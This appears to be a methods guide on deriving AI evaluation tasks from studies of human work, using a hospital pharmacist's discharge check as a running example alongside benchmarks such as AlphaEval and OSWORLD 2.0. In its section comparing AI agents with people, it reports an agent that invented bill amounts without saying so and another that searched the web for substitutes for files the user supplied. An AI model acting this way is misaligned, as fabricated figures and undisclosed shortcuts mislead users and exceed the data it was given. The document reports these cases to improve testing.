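| High potassium and poor kidney function in the blood results from day two | This was probably why the doctor stopped the ramipril | Read "acutely unwell" as a passing problem and restart the drug |
| A first spironolactone prescription dated five days before admission | The two drugs together may have raised the potassium | Note the interaction without asking whether it had already done harm |
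| The community pharmacy had only ever supplied 5-milligram doses of ramipril | The patient was right, and had never started the 10 milligrams on her doctor's record | Trust the record over the patient |
| The patient's daughter fills her pill box | There may be ramipril left at home, and the daughter must know to leave it out | Explain the change only to the patient |

Finally, the interviewer changes the facts and asks the pharmacist what she would have done if the patient's lift had arrived before the doctor called back. She says she would have sent the patient home without ramipril, arranged a blood test and called the family doctor the next morning. A few days of higher blood pressure worried her less than another rise in potassium, a priority that was not in the chart or her first account.

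Klein and colleagues call items like those in the first column critical cues. The method's main outputs include the timeline, a record of the decisions and alternatives, and a table of these cues called a critical cue inventory. A designer can use the inventory to check whether a test contains the information that experts rely on. The drug-interaction quiz, for example, contains only the fact that the two drugs interact.

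### How far the evidence supports it

In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, a doctoral report on more than thirty years of such work, Militello (2026) writes that an interviewer spends up to two hours exploring one incident and needs practice to do it well. She also reviews the evidence for the method. In one set of studies, people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. In others, separate analysts classified the interview material consistently. An independent group of nurses judged the findings of interviews with other nurses accurate, useful and specific, and some of those findings were missing from existing training materials.

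People can retell a story consistently even if it is false. The nurses' judgement is better evidence of accuracy, but nurses could also share a professional belief that is wrong.

Militello's most detailed example concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors can easily miss early on. A team at Cincinnati Children's Hospital conducted 14 critical-decision interviews with four interns, four senior trainees and six experienced physicians, and collected 23 accounts of real patients. At least two analysts extracted the cues from each account and resolved their disagreements. One important cue was poor circulation in the hands and feet, which the hospital's practice mannequins could not show. The team wrapped the mannequins' hands and feet in ice before each session so that trainees would feel the cold. The accounts also led the team to write cases in which the patient declines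 slowly, because training usually began when the illness was already severe.

Eighteen physicians then worked through three of the sepsis cases each, and recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 attempts. Militello reports that the odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, and takes this as support for the cases. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are also compatible with experts doing no better, or worse. The hospital still runs the cases in 45 two-hour sessions a year, which is good evidence that its staff find them useful but weaker evidence that the cases measure expertise.

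Studies of training often report that courses built on cognitive task analysis teach better than experts' own explanations. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies had changed both the source of the content and the design of the teaching, so some of the benefit may have come from better teaching. The omission studies are stronger evidence for a test designer, because they measure what the interviews collect.

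The method's purpose biases it toward dramatic events, because practitioners choose incidents they remember, and people remember dramatic events best. Ten interviews about difficult discharges would therefore give a poor estimate of how often discharges are difficult.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

In 1998, Militello and Hutton published applied cognitive task analysis, a simpler set of interviews. The US Navy had asked for methods that its instructors could use without years of training in psychology. Militello describes three techniques, which a designer can use together or separately.

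For the task diagram, the interviewer asks the practitioner to divide the job into three to six steps and say which of them require difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less. The pharmacist might list collecting the records, settling what the patient takes, agreeing changes with the doctor, explaining them to the patient and informing the family doctor. If she marks the second and third as difficult, the designer knows where to spend the remaining time. (Full breakdowns of goals and steps take longer and serve other purposes.)

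The knowledge audit is a set of questions about common features of expertise, such as spotting that something is out of place, improvising, or working around equipment that gives misleading information. For each one, the practitioner gives a short example from experience. The interviewer then asks which cues and strategies were involved and why a less experienced person would find it hard. The interviewer doesn't need to find one rich incident, as the critical decision method requires and beginning interviewers struggle to do.

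In the simulation interview, the practitioner works through a prepared case, on paper if necessary, then names the main events and judgements. The interviewer asks about the cues and likely errors at each. Several pharmacists can work on the same case, so the designer can see where they differ. But the designer has to supply the case, and one taken from a textbook is likely to produce textbook answers. A real incident from a critical-decision interview would be a better starting point.

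The interviewer records the answers in ready-made grids. According to Commoncog's *An easier method for extracting tacit knowledge*, the main output is a cognitive demands table, which combines results from several experts. It resembles the pharmacist's table of cues but covers a whole job instead of one afternoon.

Militello tested the techniques with graduate students in psychology who had never used cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic-warfare technicians. Subject experts and psychologists rated the results without knowing which group each student belonged to. The students had collected relevant and accurate information about the thinking involved in each job. This supports letting a test designer do the interviews after a day's training, but the study didn't measure how much the students missed.

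A designer on a small budget could reasonably start with a few task diagrams and knowledge audits, followed by two or three critical-decision interviews. Designers can take their questions from published templates such as *Protocols for CTA*. When more depends on the result, the work takes much longer. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* suggests typically more than 15 experts and three to six months for the analysis, though researchers can instead stop when new interviews add nothing. That framework is for assessing surgeons, where a faulty test could affect patients. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* (Riggle, Wadman and colleagues, 2013) favours a lighter method for analysing central venous catheter insertion, which has a largely fixed order of steps.

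### Practitioners in AI projects

AI developers seldom follow these methods closely, partly because they want data in a form their systems can use. The chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues observed wanted examples of expert teaching advice, both to train the chatbot and to judge its answers. After giving up on recording real consultations, the developers staged some. Only four people took part. The transcripts didn't look like conversations with a chatbot, and they were full of hesitations and short replies that needed a lot of editing.

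The team then built a program that simulated a lecturer typing questions about teaching, and paid 18 experts by the hour to type replies. This produced more than 130 dialogues. The format suited the product, a typed chat, but not the experts' work, which consists of private conversations with colleagues who are sometimes in difficulty. One expert could get through only two or three dialogues at a time before the problems began to repeat. Experts also said that short written replies did not fully convey their reasoning. The dialogues were too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style and used them without first evaluating them directly.

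If the simulated lecturer rarely asks questions that make a consultant stop and probe, even an excellent consultant has few chances to show that skill. The team checked the simulated lecturer's questions by having another AI model rate them. A few critical-decision interviews about real consultations, with identifying details removed, could have shown what the simulated lecturer needed to ask.

The experts had a different difficulty as co-designers. The developers had drafted grading criteria from online advice about good practice and found them too generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve the criteria, which an AI model would then apply. The experts kept drifting into judging the chatbot instead of the criteria, and one needed a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating". The experts could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected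 the AI model's scores, and they made mostly minor edits. Later the team asked experts to rate whole conversations, but they found this too tedious, so the developers did most of the rating.

This was one team at one university, and other projects may go better. Some of the remedies would take little effort. For example, one expert asked to see the criteria beforehand so that she had more time to connect them with her experience. Another wanted to edit the criteria live and watch the scores, and suggested speaking to the simulator instead of typing.

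The journalism workshop avoided some of these difficulties. Before it, Li and colleagues surveyed the participants about which uses of AI and which professional values were most important to test. They opened the workshop with an introduction to benchmarks. Groups of three or four, each with a researcher taking notes, then spent 90 minutes on a single topic, such as fact-checking or transparency. Participants wrote down their own thoughts on each question before discussing it. The questions about values were concrete, because participants had to imagine how an AI system might violate a value and then say how they would set up a test case for it. The researchers later built an example benchmark and asked practitioners for further feedback.

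A workshop like this is a good way to find out what a profession cares about, but it is less suited to finding out how people work, since journalists in a meeting room can forget steps just as surgeons do. A designer would have to visit a newsroom to learn which document a reporter opens first or what makes her doubt a figure, because twelve sets of notes on uses and values would not include those details.

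### Disagreement, self-interest and hindsight

A sceptic could object that practitioners are a poor basis for a test because they contradict each other. Often they contradict each other because their workplaces differ. In a study of bowel-cancer screening that Militello describes, researchers used task diagrams to show how the process varied between health systems. Averaging such accounts would describe a clinic that doesn't exist. The designer should instead record which conditions go with which way of working, and decide which conditions the test will represent. If pharmacists at the same hospital still disagree about the same patient, the task may have more than one acceptable answer. (Disagreement between people who grade answers is a related problem for scoring.)

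Too much agreement among experts can also mislead. Klein and MacGregor observe that experts may be unwilling to contradict one another in public for professional reasons. Interviewing practitioners separately, or having them write private notes before a group discussion, reduces a senior person's influence on what the others say.

Practitioners also have jobs to protect. One of the teaching consultants said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks", and joked that it was after her job. People with that worry might withhold what they know or set a standard no system could meet. They might also insist that the work needs a human, as most of the consultants did. The consultants had a good reason, because lecturers confide in them about problems that could damage a career. The designer can check such claims by asking for specific incidents, comparing them with records and consulting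 the people who receive the work. Asking about motives won't settle them. If family doctors never use a section of the discharge letter that pharmacists call essential, the test probably shouldn't penalise a system for leaving it out.

Practitioners may be more willing to share what they know if they are told clearly how it will be used. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether a developer will use the material for training, evaluation or deployment. This choice also affects the evaluation, because a system trained on the practitioners' answers could score well by reproducing them.

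The most serious objection is that people make up reasons afterwards. The pharmacist may believe that she acted on the potassium result when she actually acted on the doctor's tone on the telephone. Asking what she saw is safer than asking why she acted, and the hospital's computer logs can confirm whether she opened the blood results before making her calls. Neither check proves that the result influenced her.

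Klein and MacGregor suggest corroborating interviews with experiments in which researchers vary the information in a case and observe how an expert's judgement changes. The designer could give one group of pharmacists the case with a high potassium reading and another group the same case with a normal one. If both groups make the same recommendation about ramipril, the reading probably matters less than it seemed from the interview. If the recommendations differ, the designer has evidence that the reading belongs in the test, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

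## Writing down the structure of the work

Interviews and observation produce transcripts, timelines and tables of cues, most of them about single cases. To build a test, a designer also needs a description of the whole job that shows its parts and how they depend on one another. Two methods from human factors provide this. Hierarchical task analysis breaks the work into goals and the steps that achieve them. Work domain analysis describes the purposes, limits and resources that apply no matter how someone does the job.

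### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett and Keith Duncan developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s, originally for training operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion studies listed a worker's movements, which describes little of a job that consists mostly of watching instruments and deciding what to do. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, reports that the method has been used continuously for more than 30 years, for purposes including interface design, error prediction and workload assessment.

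The analyst starts with goals. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, reasons that people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes depending on the circumstances, so a list of actions without their aims can mislead. It is best to write each goal as a state of affairs that someone could check. For example, a pharmacist could complete the action "Call the doctor" by leaving a message that nobody hears, so the goal should be "The doctor has decided whether to restart ramipril."

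The analyst then divides the main goal into sub-goals, and those into smaller ones. The sub-goals under each goal must not overlap, and must together cover all of it. Each goal is part of an operation, the method's basic unit, along with an input (the situation that calls for action), an action, and feedback (the evidence that the person has reached the goal). Annett warns that analysts often ignore feedback. A test designer should write it down, because it describes success before anyone drafts a scoring rule.

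A plan states when to pursue each sub-goal. Some plans are fixed sequences, some are choices that depend on a condition, and some require doing two things at once. In Annett's example of a supermarket checkout, the cashier sets up the till at the start of the shift, serves customers as they come and closes the till at the end, but cleans the conveyor only after a spillage and calls the supervisor only when a problem is too hard to handle alone. Entering a price involves up to five sub-operations, and the cashier chooses among them by noticing whether the goods are loose and whether the bar code is missing or fails to read. A list without plans would suggest that every cashier does all of these things for every customer.

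Since an analyst could go on dividing goals forever, Annett and Duncan proposed a rule for stopping. The analyst stops dividing an operation when *p* × *c* is acceptably low, where *p* is the probability of failing at the operation and *c* is the cost of that failure. Suppose a hospital will accept an expected loss of £5 per operation for each discharge (all these figures are invented). Preparing take-home medicines goes wrong once in 200 discharges, and each failure costs £40 to put right. The expected loss is 20 pence, so the analyst stops there. Explaining the differences between two medication lists goes wrong once in 20 discharges, and each failure costs £2,000. The expected loss is £100, so the analyst divides that operation further. Annett accepts that both *p* and *c* are often estimates.

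The right amount of detail also depends on the purpose. *Medication reconciliation at admission and discharge*, a study that timed hospital staff, divided the admission work into four groups of tasks but treated discharge as a single task, preparing the prescription. That was enough detail to time the work, but it would be far too little to design a test.

Annett's full procedure has seven steps. The analyst decides what the analysis is for, agrees on the goals and measures of success with the people concerned, and chooses sources of information. The analyst then drafts the breakdown, asks the same people to correct it, identifies the operations that matter most, and forms hypotheses about why performance fails, testing them where possible. Agreeing on the goals can be the hardest part. A ward manager may want the bed free by noon, while the pharmacist wants a correct list. Annett advises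 raising such differences early without imposing a solution.

### The discharge check as goals and plans

The breakdown below covers the 74-year-old woman's discharge and uses what the pharmacist said in the invented interview. Each goal in it is a state that an observer could check.

| Number | Goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The patient goes home on the right medicines, and those who look after her know what they are | Do 1, then 2. If a difference needs a doctor's decision, do 3. Then do 4, 5 and 6 in any order. If the patient has to leave before the doctor decides, do 7 first |
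| 1 | It is clear what she took before admission | Do 1.1 and 1.2 in either order. If they disagree, do 1.3 |
| 1.1 | The pharmacist has the family doctor's list | |
| 1.2 | The pharmacist has the patient's own account | |
| 1.3 | The pharmacist has the community pharmacy's supply history | |
| 2 | Every difference between the old and new medicines has a reason | For each difference, do 2.1. If the notes give no clear reason, do 2.2 |
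| 2.1 | The pharmacist knows what the notes say about it | |
| 2.2 | The pharmacist has a likely reason, based on blood results and prescription dates | |
| 3 | The doctor has decided each open question | Do 3.1, then 3.2 |
| 3.1 | A proposal is ready for the doctor | |
| 3.2 | The doctor has accepted or changed the proposal | |
| 4 | The medicines are ready to take home | |
| 5 | The patient and her daughter know what to take and what to leave out | |
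| 6 | The family doctor and community pharmacy have the list, with a reason for each change | |
| 7 | A safe temporary plan covers the time until the doctor decides | |

A full analysis would divide goals 5 and 6 further, since a misunderstood instruction can do as much harm as a wrong prescription.

Much of this appears in written procedures. In *A Transition of Care Service to Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, the protocol for a trial with heart patients, the pharmacist reviews the discharge prescriptions, reconciles the medicines, records the changes along with actions for the patient and the family doctor, and arranges the supply if needed. The summary of these duties doesn't cover what to do when the doctor is unreachable and the lift is waiting. Goal 7 comes from that situation.

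An analyst who works only from documents gets a breakdown of work as imagined. *Protocols versus practice*, a study of how community pharmacists in England check prescriptions, built a hierarchical task analysis from eight written procedures. The analysis had six main sub-tasks, 28 smaller ones and eight plans. The eight documents were very similar, and those from independent pharmacies were identical to a professional association's template, so together they are closer to one source than eight. Five expert pharmacists then helped refine the analysis, but they included managers, superintendents and owners, who may know the procedure better than the daily routine. This was reasonable for the researchers, who wanted a model of the protocol to compare with practice, but a test designer who stopped there would be testing compliance with the template.

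### Work domain analysis

Work domain analysis is the first phase of cognitive work analysis, a framework that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed for nuclear power stations and other complex workplaces. Kim Vicente later reworked the framework in a widely used textbook. In a highly automated plant, computers handle the routine work, leaving people to deal with events that nobody foresaw and no procedure covers. Rasmussen and Vicente therefore wanted to describe the limits that any successful response must stay within.

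*Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005), a guide from Australia's defence research organisation, illustrates the difference with a house. Someone who watches the residents will report that they come in through the front door, but may never see them climb through a window when they forget their keys. A description of the walls, doors and windows covers both routes and every other way in.

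The analyst describes the work at five levels. *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit* presents these levels as questions about a hospital unit, and the table below adapts those questions to the discharge check.

| Level | Question | Discharge check |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why does the check exist? | To keep the patient on safe and effective treatment after she leaves, under the hospital's rule that a doctor decides whether to restart a drug |
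| Values and priorities | How would anyone know that it works? | Few harmful drug effects, an accurate list, a prompt departure, a patient who can manage her treatment |
| Purpose-related functions | What functions does that require? | Establishing the medication history, deciding treatment, passing on information, supplying medicines, monitoring after discharge |
| Object-related processes | What can each resource do, and what are its limits? | The family doctor's record lists prescriptions, which she may not have followed. The pharmacy's history shows what she collected, her pill box what she has set out to take, and a blood test her potassium on one day |
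| Physical objects | What is there to work with? | Records, blood samples, pill box, tablets left at home, telephones |

Links connect each entry to entries a level up, which show why it is there, and to entries a level down, which show how the workplace provides it. Establishing the medication history matters because the list has to be accurate, and the pharmacy's supply records and the pill box are both means of doing it. The links describe what is available rather than what people do. In Vicente's example, which Naikar and colleagues adapt, a fireplace is a structural means of keeping warm, while lighting the fire is an action.

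The entries are also categories, not particular cases. For the house, an analyst would write "cooking", which covers boiling pasta and frying fish. This keeps the description short, but nobody can use it to find out how often the residents fry fish.

A second dimension divides the whole into parts, usually drawn as columns across the five levels. For the discharge check, the parts could be the ward, the patient's home, the family doctor's practice and the community pharmacy, with each record or object as a component. The resources for establishing the history are mostly outside the hospital, so a designer who takes all the test material from the hospital's computer leaves out three of the four parts.

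What counts as a part depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. *Opportunities and Recommendations for Improving Medication Safety* draws it around a typical primary care office, because that office coordinates the rest of a patient's care outside hospital. If the boundary of the discharge check were the hospital's front door, the pill box would not be in the table, and any test task that depended on it would be lost too.

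Each later phase of cognitive work analysis narrows the possibilities further. Control task analysis identifies what has to be done, and strategies analysis covers the different ways of doing it. The fourth phase examines who does what and how they cooperate, and the fifth examines the perceptual and thinking skills they need. An analyst can stop after any phase, and many published applications use only the first.

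### Test tasks that each method suggests

A hierarchical task analysis is useful for designing tests of order and timing. Suppose the doctor calls back an hour after the patient has left and rejects the pharmacist's proposal. The list already sent out is now wrong, so goals 5 and 6 are no longer met. A test task could deliver the doctor's decision late and check whether the AI system corrects every copy of the list and tells the daughter. The five-level table doesn't show the order of the work, so a designer using it alone would probably not think of this test.

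The lowest-level steps also provide a checklist for possible errors. *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* divides dispensing into nine main sub-tasks and uses a standard method for predicting human error to identify 88 potential errors, including 28 in producing labels and 28 in the final check of the medicines. Each error could become a test case in which the designer plants it and sees whether the system catches it. The counts show where there are many ways to go wrong, but not which errors are common.

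Work domain analysis is better for generating tests in which the usual method is unavailable. Goal 1.3 depends on the community pharmacy, which may be shut on a Sunday. In the five-level table, the pill box and the tablets left at home serve the same function as the pharmacy, so a good answer would be to ask the daughter to read out the labels. The numbered breakdown would not have suggested this test, which a system fails if it guesses the dose or reports that it can't complete the history.

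The table also shows where values conflict. A prompt departure and an accurate list are both on the second level, and on a busy afternoon the patient may not be able to have both. The designer can write two versions of a case, one where the missing fact is trivial and one where missing it is dangerous, and check that the system delays the patient only in the second. The numbered breakdown has a branch for a patient who must leave early, but it doesn't include a reason to choose one branch over the other.

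An imaginative designer could eventually produce all of these tasks with either method. For example, an analyst who keeps asking "what if?" while writing plans will think of the closed pharmacy sooner or later. Human factors researchers who have applied both methods to the same system describe the results as complementary, which fits the discharge example.

### How far analysts agree, and how long it takes

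There is little direct evidence for either method that two analysts studying the same job would produce the same breakdown. Annett acknowledges this for hierarchical task analysis. He suggests that the best evidence of its value may be its continued use over 30 years, but widely used methods can still be unreliable.

Most of the studies he reviews are about how difficult the method is. Patrick, Gregov and Halliday (2000) taught students four main features of the method, then asked them to analyse painting a door or making a cup of tea. The students did poorly on 13 criteria, particularly at building an adequate hierarchy. They did better after improved training, but problems remained. Since students struggled with such simple tasks, a designer new to the method shouldn't expect to analyse a hospital discharge correctly at the first attempt.

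Practitioners of the method also skip parts of it. Ainsworth and Marshall's 1998 survey of 30 task analyses in the defence industry found that only half specified a stopping rule and only a minority reported their recommendations and where those came from. Annett insists that the method is a way of finding the causes of failure, not merely of describing a task, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Hierarchical Task Analysis* lists being primarily descriptive among its disadvantages. The omissions may explain this disagreement, because analysts who skip the last two of Annett's steps will produce only a description.

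*Lessons from a comparison of work domain models* (Burns, Bisantz and Roth, 2004) compares independently developed models of two military command-and-control environments. The models had similar content and similar types of entry. Some differences came from the models' scope and detail, and others from modelling choices, such as how to treat sensors and represent abstract constraints. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* reports the same pattern for models of two naval combat vessels, where one analysis used a single model and the other used several linked ones. In both comparisons the systems were similar but not identical, which makes it hard to separate disagreement between analysts from real differences between the systems. The researchers in the naval study were also comparing their own models.

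For a test designer, it matters more that analysts agree on content than on layout. If only one of two analysts lists the pill box, the other's test will lack a task, whereas it makes little difference if both list it but one calls it a record and the other an object.

Pooling several people's analyses is a practical remedy. *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram* tested a related method, from the strategies phase of cognitive work analysis, with novice analysts. The analysts did only moderately well individually, but combining their results into one model improved reliability and validity. The finding may not carry over fully to the two methods described here. Even so, having two people draft separately and then merge their drafts is little trouble compared with discovering a missing branch after the test is in use.

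Both methods take a long time. Stanton and Stevenage (1998) gave nine engineering students up to four hours of training and practice in 11 human factors methods and, a week later, had them use each one to evaluate a car radio. Hierarchical task analysis took the longest, and it also felt the longest to the students. Analyzing a hospital discharge would probably take longer still, because it has far more branches than using a car radio. Naikar and colleagues write that cognitive work analysis can be slow and laborious even for experts, and that it had mostly been used by people who helped develop it or could learn from someone experienced. Their guide was meant to change this, but its procedure has nine steps, and the analyst drafts the model three times before validating it.

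The purpose of the test can limit how much of the job needs to be described in detail. A designer who wants 20 tasks on one duty needs a detailed breakdown of only that duty and a one-page table for the rest of the job.

### When a new tool changes the work

Both methods usually begin with work as people do it today, and this is the main objection to basing a test on them. A hospital that buys an AI system will change how its pharmacists work, perhaps a great deal. A test copied from current practice would then measure how well the system does a job that no longer exists in that form.

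In *Anticipating the effects of technology change*, Woods and Dekker (2001) call this difficulty the envisioned world problem. Researchers study the present workplace to design for a future one, but the new technology will transform the practice they studied. They can't observe the future workplace, and people's predictions about it can be both confident and wrong.

Ordinary software has this effect too. When a doctor stops a drug, the community pharmacy has to find out, or it may keep supplying it. *CancelRx implementation* followed pharmacies as they adopted an electronic message that tells them when a prescription is cancelled. It divided the pharmacy's work into six tasks, beginning with receiving the news, investigating it and matching it to the right prescription. The news could come by telephone or fax, in a note on another prescription, from the patient, or through the new message.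 Pharmacy staff used to do the matching, but the software could now do it. A test built before the change might have graded an AI system on interpreting a faxed note about ramipril. That skill would matter less over time, but the pharmacy would still need to know that the ramipril had been stopped.

Some studies describe work in order to help change it. For *Pharmaceutical Analysis of Inpatient Prescriptions*, researchers shadowed 16 pharmacists in five French hospitals as a first step towards designing software to support them. The observations are a sound basis for a first design, but they will be out of date once the software changes how the pharmacists work.

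### How AI agents and people do the same jobs

An AI system may also work differently from the people it helps or replaces. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and AI agents do the same tasks. They designed 16 computer-based tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or building a company web page. They gave each task to three hired freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any tools they liked, and to four AI agent set-ups.

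The researchers recorded every mouse and keyboard action along with images of the screen. Software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged related pieces into steps, working up from small to large, and named the goal of each step. The result resembles a hierarchical task analysis, but nobody had to write it by hand. It has no plans, because a recording shows what someone did on one occasion, not what they would have done if a file had been missing. The researchers also had a language model check whether the actions in each step fitted the named goal, and 92.8 per cent of the human steps passed. The model's verdicts agreed reasonably well with people's.

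The agents and the people shared 83 per cent of their main steps, almost always in the same order, but they carried them out differently. People edited spreadsheets and slides on screen, while the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, with a program-use rate of 93.8 per cent. When the researchers compared finer steps, the agents matched 34.9 per cent of the steps of people who programmed, but only 7.1 per cent of the steps of people who didn't.

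This suggests that the objection applies more to detailed breakdowns than to general ones. A test that awards marks for opening each file and typing in the figures would penalise an agent that reached a correct result with a program. Graders could assess both manual entry and the use of a program by checking whether the figures in the spreadsheet are right.

But grading only the finished product would also miss failures in the steps that led to it. In one task, an agent that could not read the amounts on images of bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. In another, an agent had trouble with the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. The reports were public, so this did little harm, but doing the same with a patient's records could be serious. The agents, which were built on models from 2024 and 2025, had success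 rates 32.5 to 49.5 per cent below those of the freelancers. Even if that gap has changed, the examples show that a system can fail at a step that gives people no trouble.

This affects Annett and Duncan's stopping rule. A pharmacist almost never fails to read a printed dose, so an analyst using human failure rates would stop dividing the work at "has the family doctor's list". If the system under test might misread a scanned list, or invent one, the analyst should use the system's failure rate and keep dividing the work, down to the reading of each entry. If nobody knows that rate, a short trial with the system is a better guide than a pharmacist's sense of what is easy.

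Wang and colleagues also found signs of the change that Woods and Dekker describe. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People working without AI matched one another on 84 per cent of their steps. Those who used AI for a single step, such as asking for design ideas, still worked much like them, matching on 76.8 per cent. Those who handed over the whole task matched on only 40.3 per cent, and spent their time reviewing and repairing the AI's output instead of producing their own. Using AI for a step made people 24.3 per cent faster, while handing over the task made them 17.7 per cent slower.

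The last comparison rests on only about three workflows. About twelve of the human workflows, a quarter of the total, used AI, and three quarters of those used it only for single steps. The researchers add that people with less expertise were more likely to hand everything over to AI, so their inexperience may explain some of the slowness. Still, handing over a task plausibly replaces one job with another, and a test of the old job would not show how well people do the new one.

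### What a description of constraints keeps and loses

Naikar and colleagues argue that a list of tasks covers only the situations the analyst foresaw, while a description of constraints also covers new ones. The same reasoning applies to new tools. The patient's potassium must not rise to a dangerous level, and the family doctor needs to know why the ramipril was stopped, no matter who prepares the discharge list or what software they use. A designer can make both constraints conditions for passing a test, and they will still apply when the telephone call to the ward is no longer part of the work.

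In the bills task, the useful constraint is that every figure must come from a bill the user supplied. This catches the invented numbers whether a person types the figures or an agent writes a program. The instruction "Open each bill and enter the amount" would also have caught them, but only by requiring one way of working.

The contrast is less sharp than Naikar and colleagues make it. They criticise methods that record sequences of behaviour, but Annett's version starts with goals because people reach them by different routes. In the discharge breakdown, the goal "every difference has a reason" would still apply after almost any change of software. The plans and the lowest-level steps are more likely to change, since they depend on who holds which record and how people reach one another. A designer who writes goals as states and stops dividing them early gets much of the durability of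 a constraint without learning a second method.

Constraints can change as well. Rasmussen and his colleagues distinguished causal constraints, which come from physical laws, from intentional ones, which come from rules, conventions and people's aims. Ramipril and spironolactone will raise potassium whichever computer system a hospital uses. The rule that a doctor must decide whether to restart the ramipril is intentional, and a hospital could let pharmacists decide instead. New technology also directly changes the lower two levels of the table by adding and removing resources. Designers can therefore expect test conditions based on pharmacology to last longest and those based on hospital policy or equipment to need checking.

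An analyst can use the links between levels to anticipate some of these effects. *Using work domain analysis to evaluate the impact of technological change* (2011) describes tracing a change in one component up to the purposes of the whole system, and its case study found changes that made performance worse as well as better. Suppose an AI system compiles the medication history from electronic records, so the pharmacist no longer asks the patient. Following the links up from that conversation shows that it served two of the values in the table, by making the list more accurate and by giving the pharmacist a chance to notice that the patient was confused about her tablets. The new system might produce a more accurate list but remove that chance, so the test needs a task in which the records are perfect but the patient has misunderstood her tablets.

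A description of constraints leaves out sequence, timing and frequency, all of which a test needs. Without frequencies, a designer can't tell whether a case is typical or rare. The description also shows which responses are acceptable, but not which ones a busy pharmacist would consider good practice. An AI system could stay within every limit in the five-level table and still produce a list in an order that makes the family doctor search for the changes.

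The breakdown also doesn't describe work that exists only because of the new tool. If pharmacists start checking lists drafted by an AI system, they will need to notice a plausible dose that appears in none of the records, an error that a colleague would rarely make. A study of present practice wouldn't lead a designer to test for this. Designers can find such tasks before release by giving a few pharmacists a prototype, watching what they do with it for a week or two, and adding the new steps to the breakdown. However, pharmacists who know they are trying something out will probably check the prototype's lists more carefully than they would after a year of finding them correct.

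## Turning a workflow into test tasks

The discharge breakdown and the five-level table describe the pharmacist's work, but nobody can run an AI system on them. To make a test task, the designer picks one real or plausible instance of the work and supplies everything the system will need. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) packages each task with a request in ordinary language, a settings file, the input documents, a scoring program and sometimes a reference answer. Each choice about what goes in the package can make the task easier or harder than the job.

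### Where the task starts and stops

Practitioners may describe a job in a way that leaves out most of the work. A clinical-trial data company working with Lu and colleagues first said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a structured data format. The researchers learned in meetings that staff had to work out which phase of the trial each passage referred to, extract rules, match them to fields on a form and check the result. They and the company then had to decide how much of this to test. The final tasks cover visit windows, the ranges of dates in which a patient may attend. Moving one visit shifts the later ones, so the calculation is hard, but it has a definite answer. Doing it well doesn't show that a system can build the rest of the form.

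A task that ends when the system hands in its work doesn't test how the system handles corrections. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) includes some tasks in which an AI agent produces chapters of teaching material and then receives requests for changes, such as adding a visual. The agent has to edit the affected scenes without remaking the others.

### Files and instructions

A designer can use real files, alter them or invent them. Real files contain faults that nobody would think to invent, but they often contain private information too. For *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with fake ones. They also asked freelancers for better copies of low-resolution images. This made the projects cleaner, although many jobs involve working from bad scans.

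Anonymising files can also destroy evidence. The 74-year-old woman started spironolactone five days before her admission, which helps to explain her high potassium. If someone changed each date at random to protect her identity, that clue would disappear. Moving every date by the same number of days would preserve it.

Invented files tend to be too consistent. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, makes identifiers, dates and amounts agree across a user's records to prevent accidental contradictions that would make a task unsolvable. But real records often conflict, so a designer who invents files has to add conflicts deliberately, as XLANG Lab does in some of its tasks.

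The instructions can give away part of the answer. Gupta and Chandwani had experts write a workflow file for each type of task, with the recommended steps and common failures. The agent receives this file as guidance, and the grading criteria follow the same steps. This suits a company that would give its own system such a file. But a test of whether a system checks the blood results without being told to has to leave that step out of the file.

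### Tools, time and other people

A model's score depends on the software it works through. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in four commercial agent products, and its score ranged from 53.45 out of 100 in Codex to 64.41 in Claude Code. A hospital would therefore learn most from testing the product it intends to buy, connected to the record systems its pharmacists use.

The available tools can also change what a task measures. Epoch AI found that about 15 per cent of the tasks in the original OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, needed only typed commands in a terminal. In another 30 per cent, commands and short programs could replace much of the clicking. This doesn't matter to a buyer who cares only about the finished spreadsheet, but it weakens any claim about how well a system uses a desktop.

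Time limits in a test often reflect the evaluator's budget. Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from professional projects, stops each run after five hours, although the original projects took people days or weeks. Only 3.8 per cent of runs timed out, so the limit probably had little effect on the scores. The pharmacist's time limit, by contrast, comes from the patient's lift home, and a system facing it has to decide what it can safely leave unfinished.

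Other people are the hardest part of a job to reproduce. *OSWORLD 2.0* sends emails and chat messages while the agent is working, and includes a simulated user, a program that answers questions from a fixed set of facts. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using untidy receipts. A new email changes the situation partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency. In the first round of tests, agents often guessed when they should have asked, and missed information that arrived mid-task.

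A simulated person is usually more patient and articulate than a doctor on a ward round. Telling a system that it may contact a doctor can also hint that information is missing. The designer can remove this hint by listing the same contacts in every task, including tasks that require no questions.
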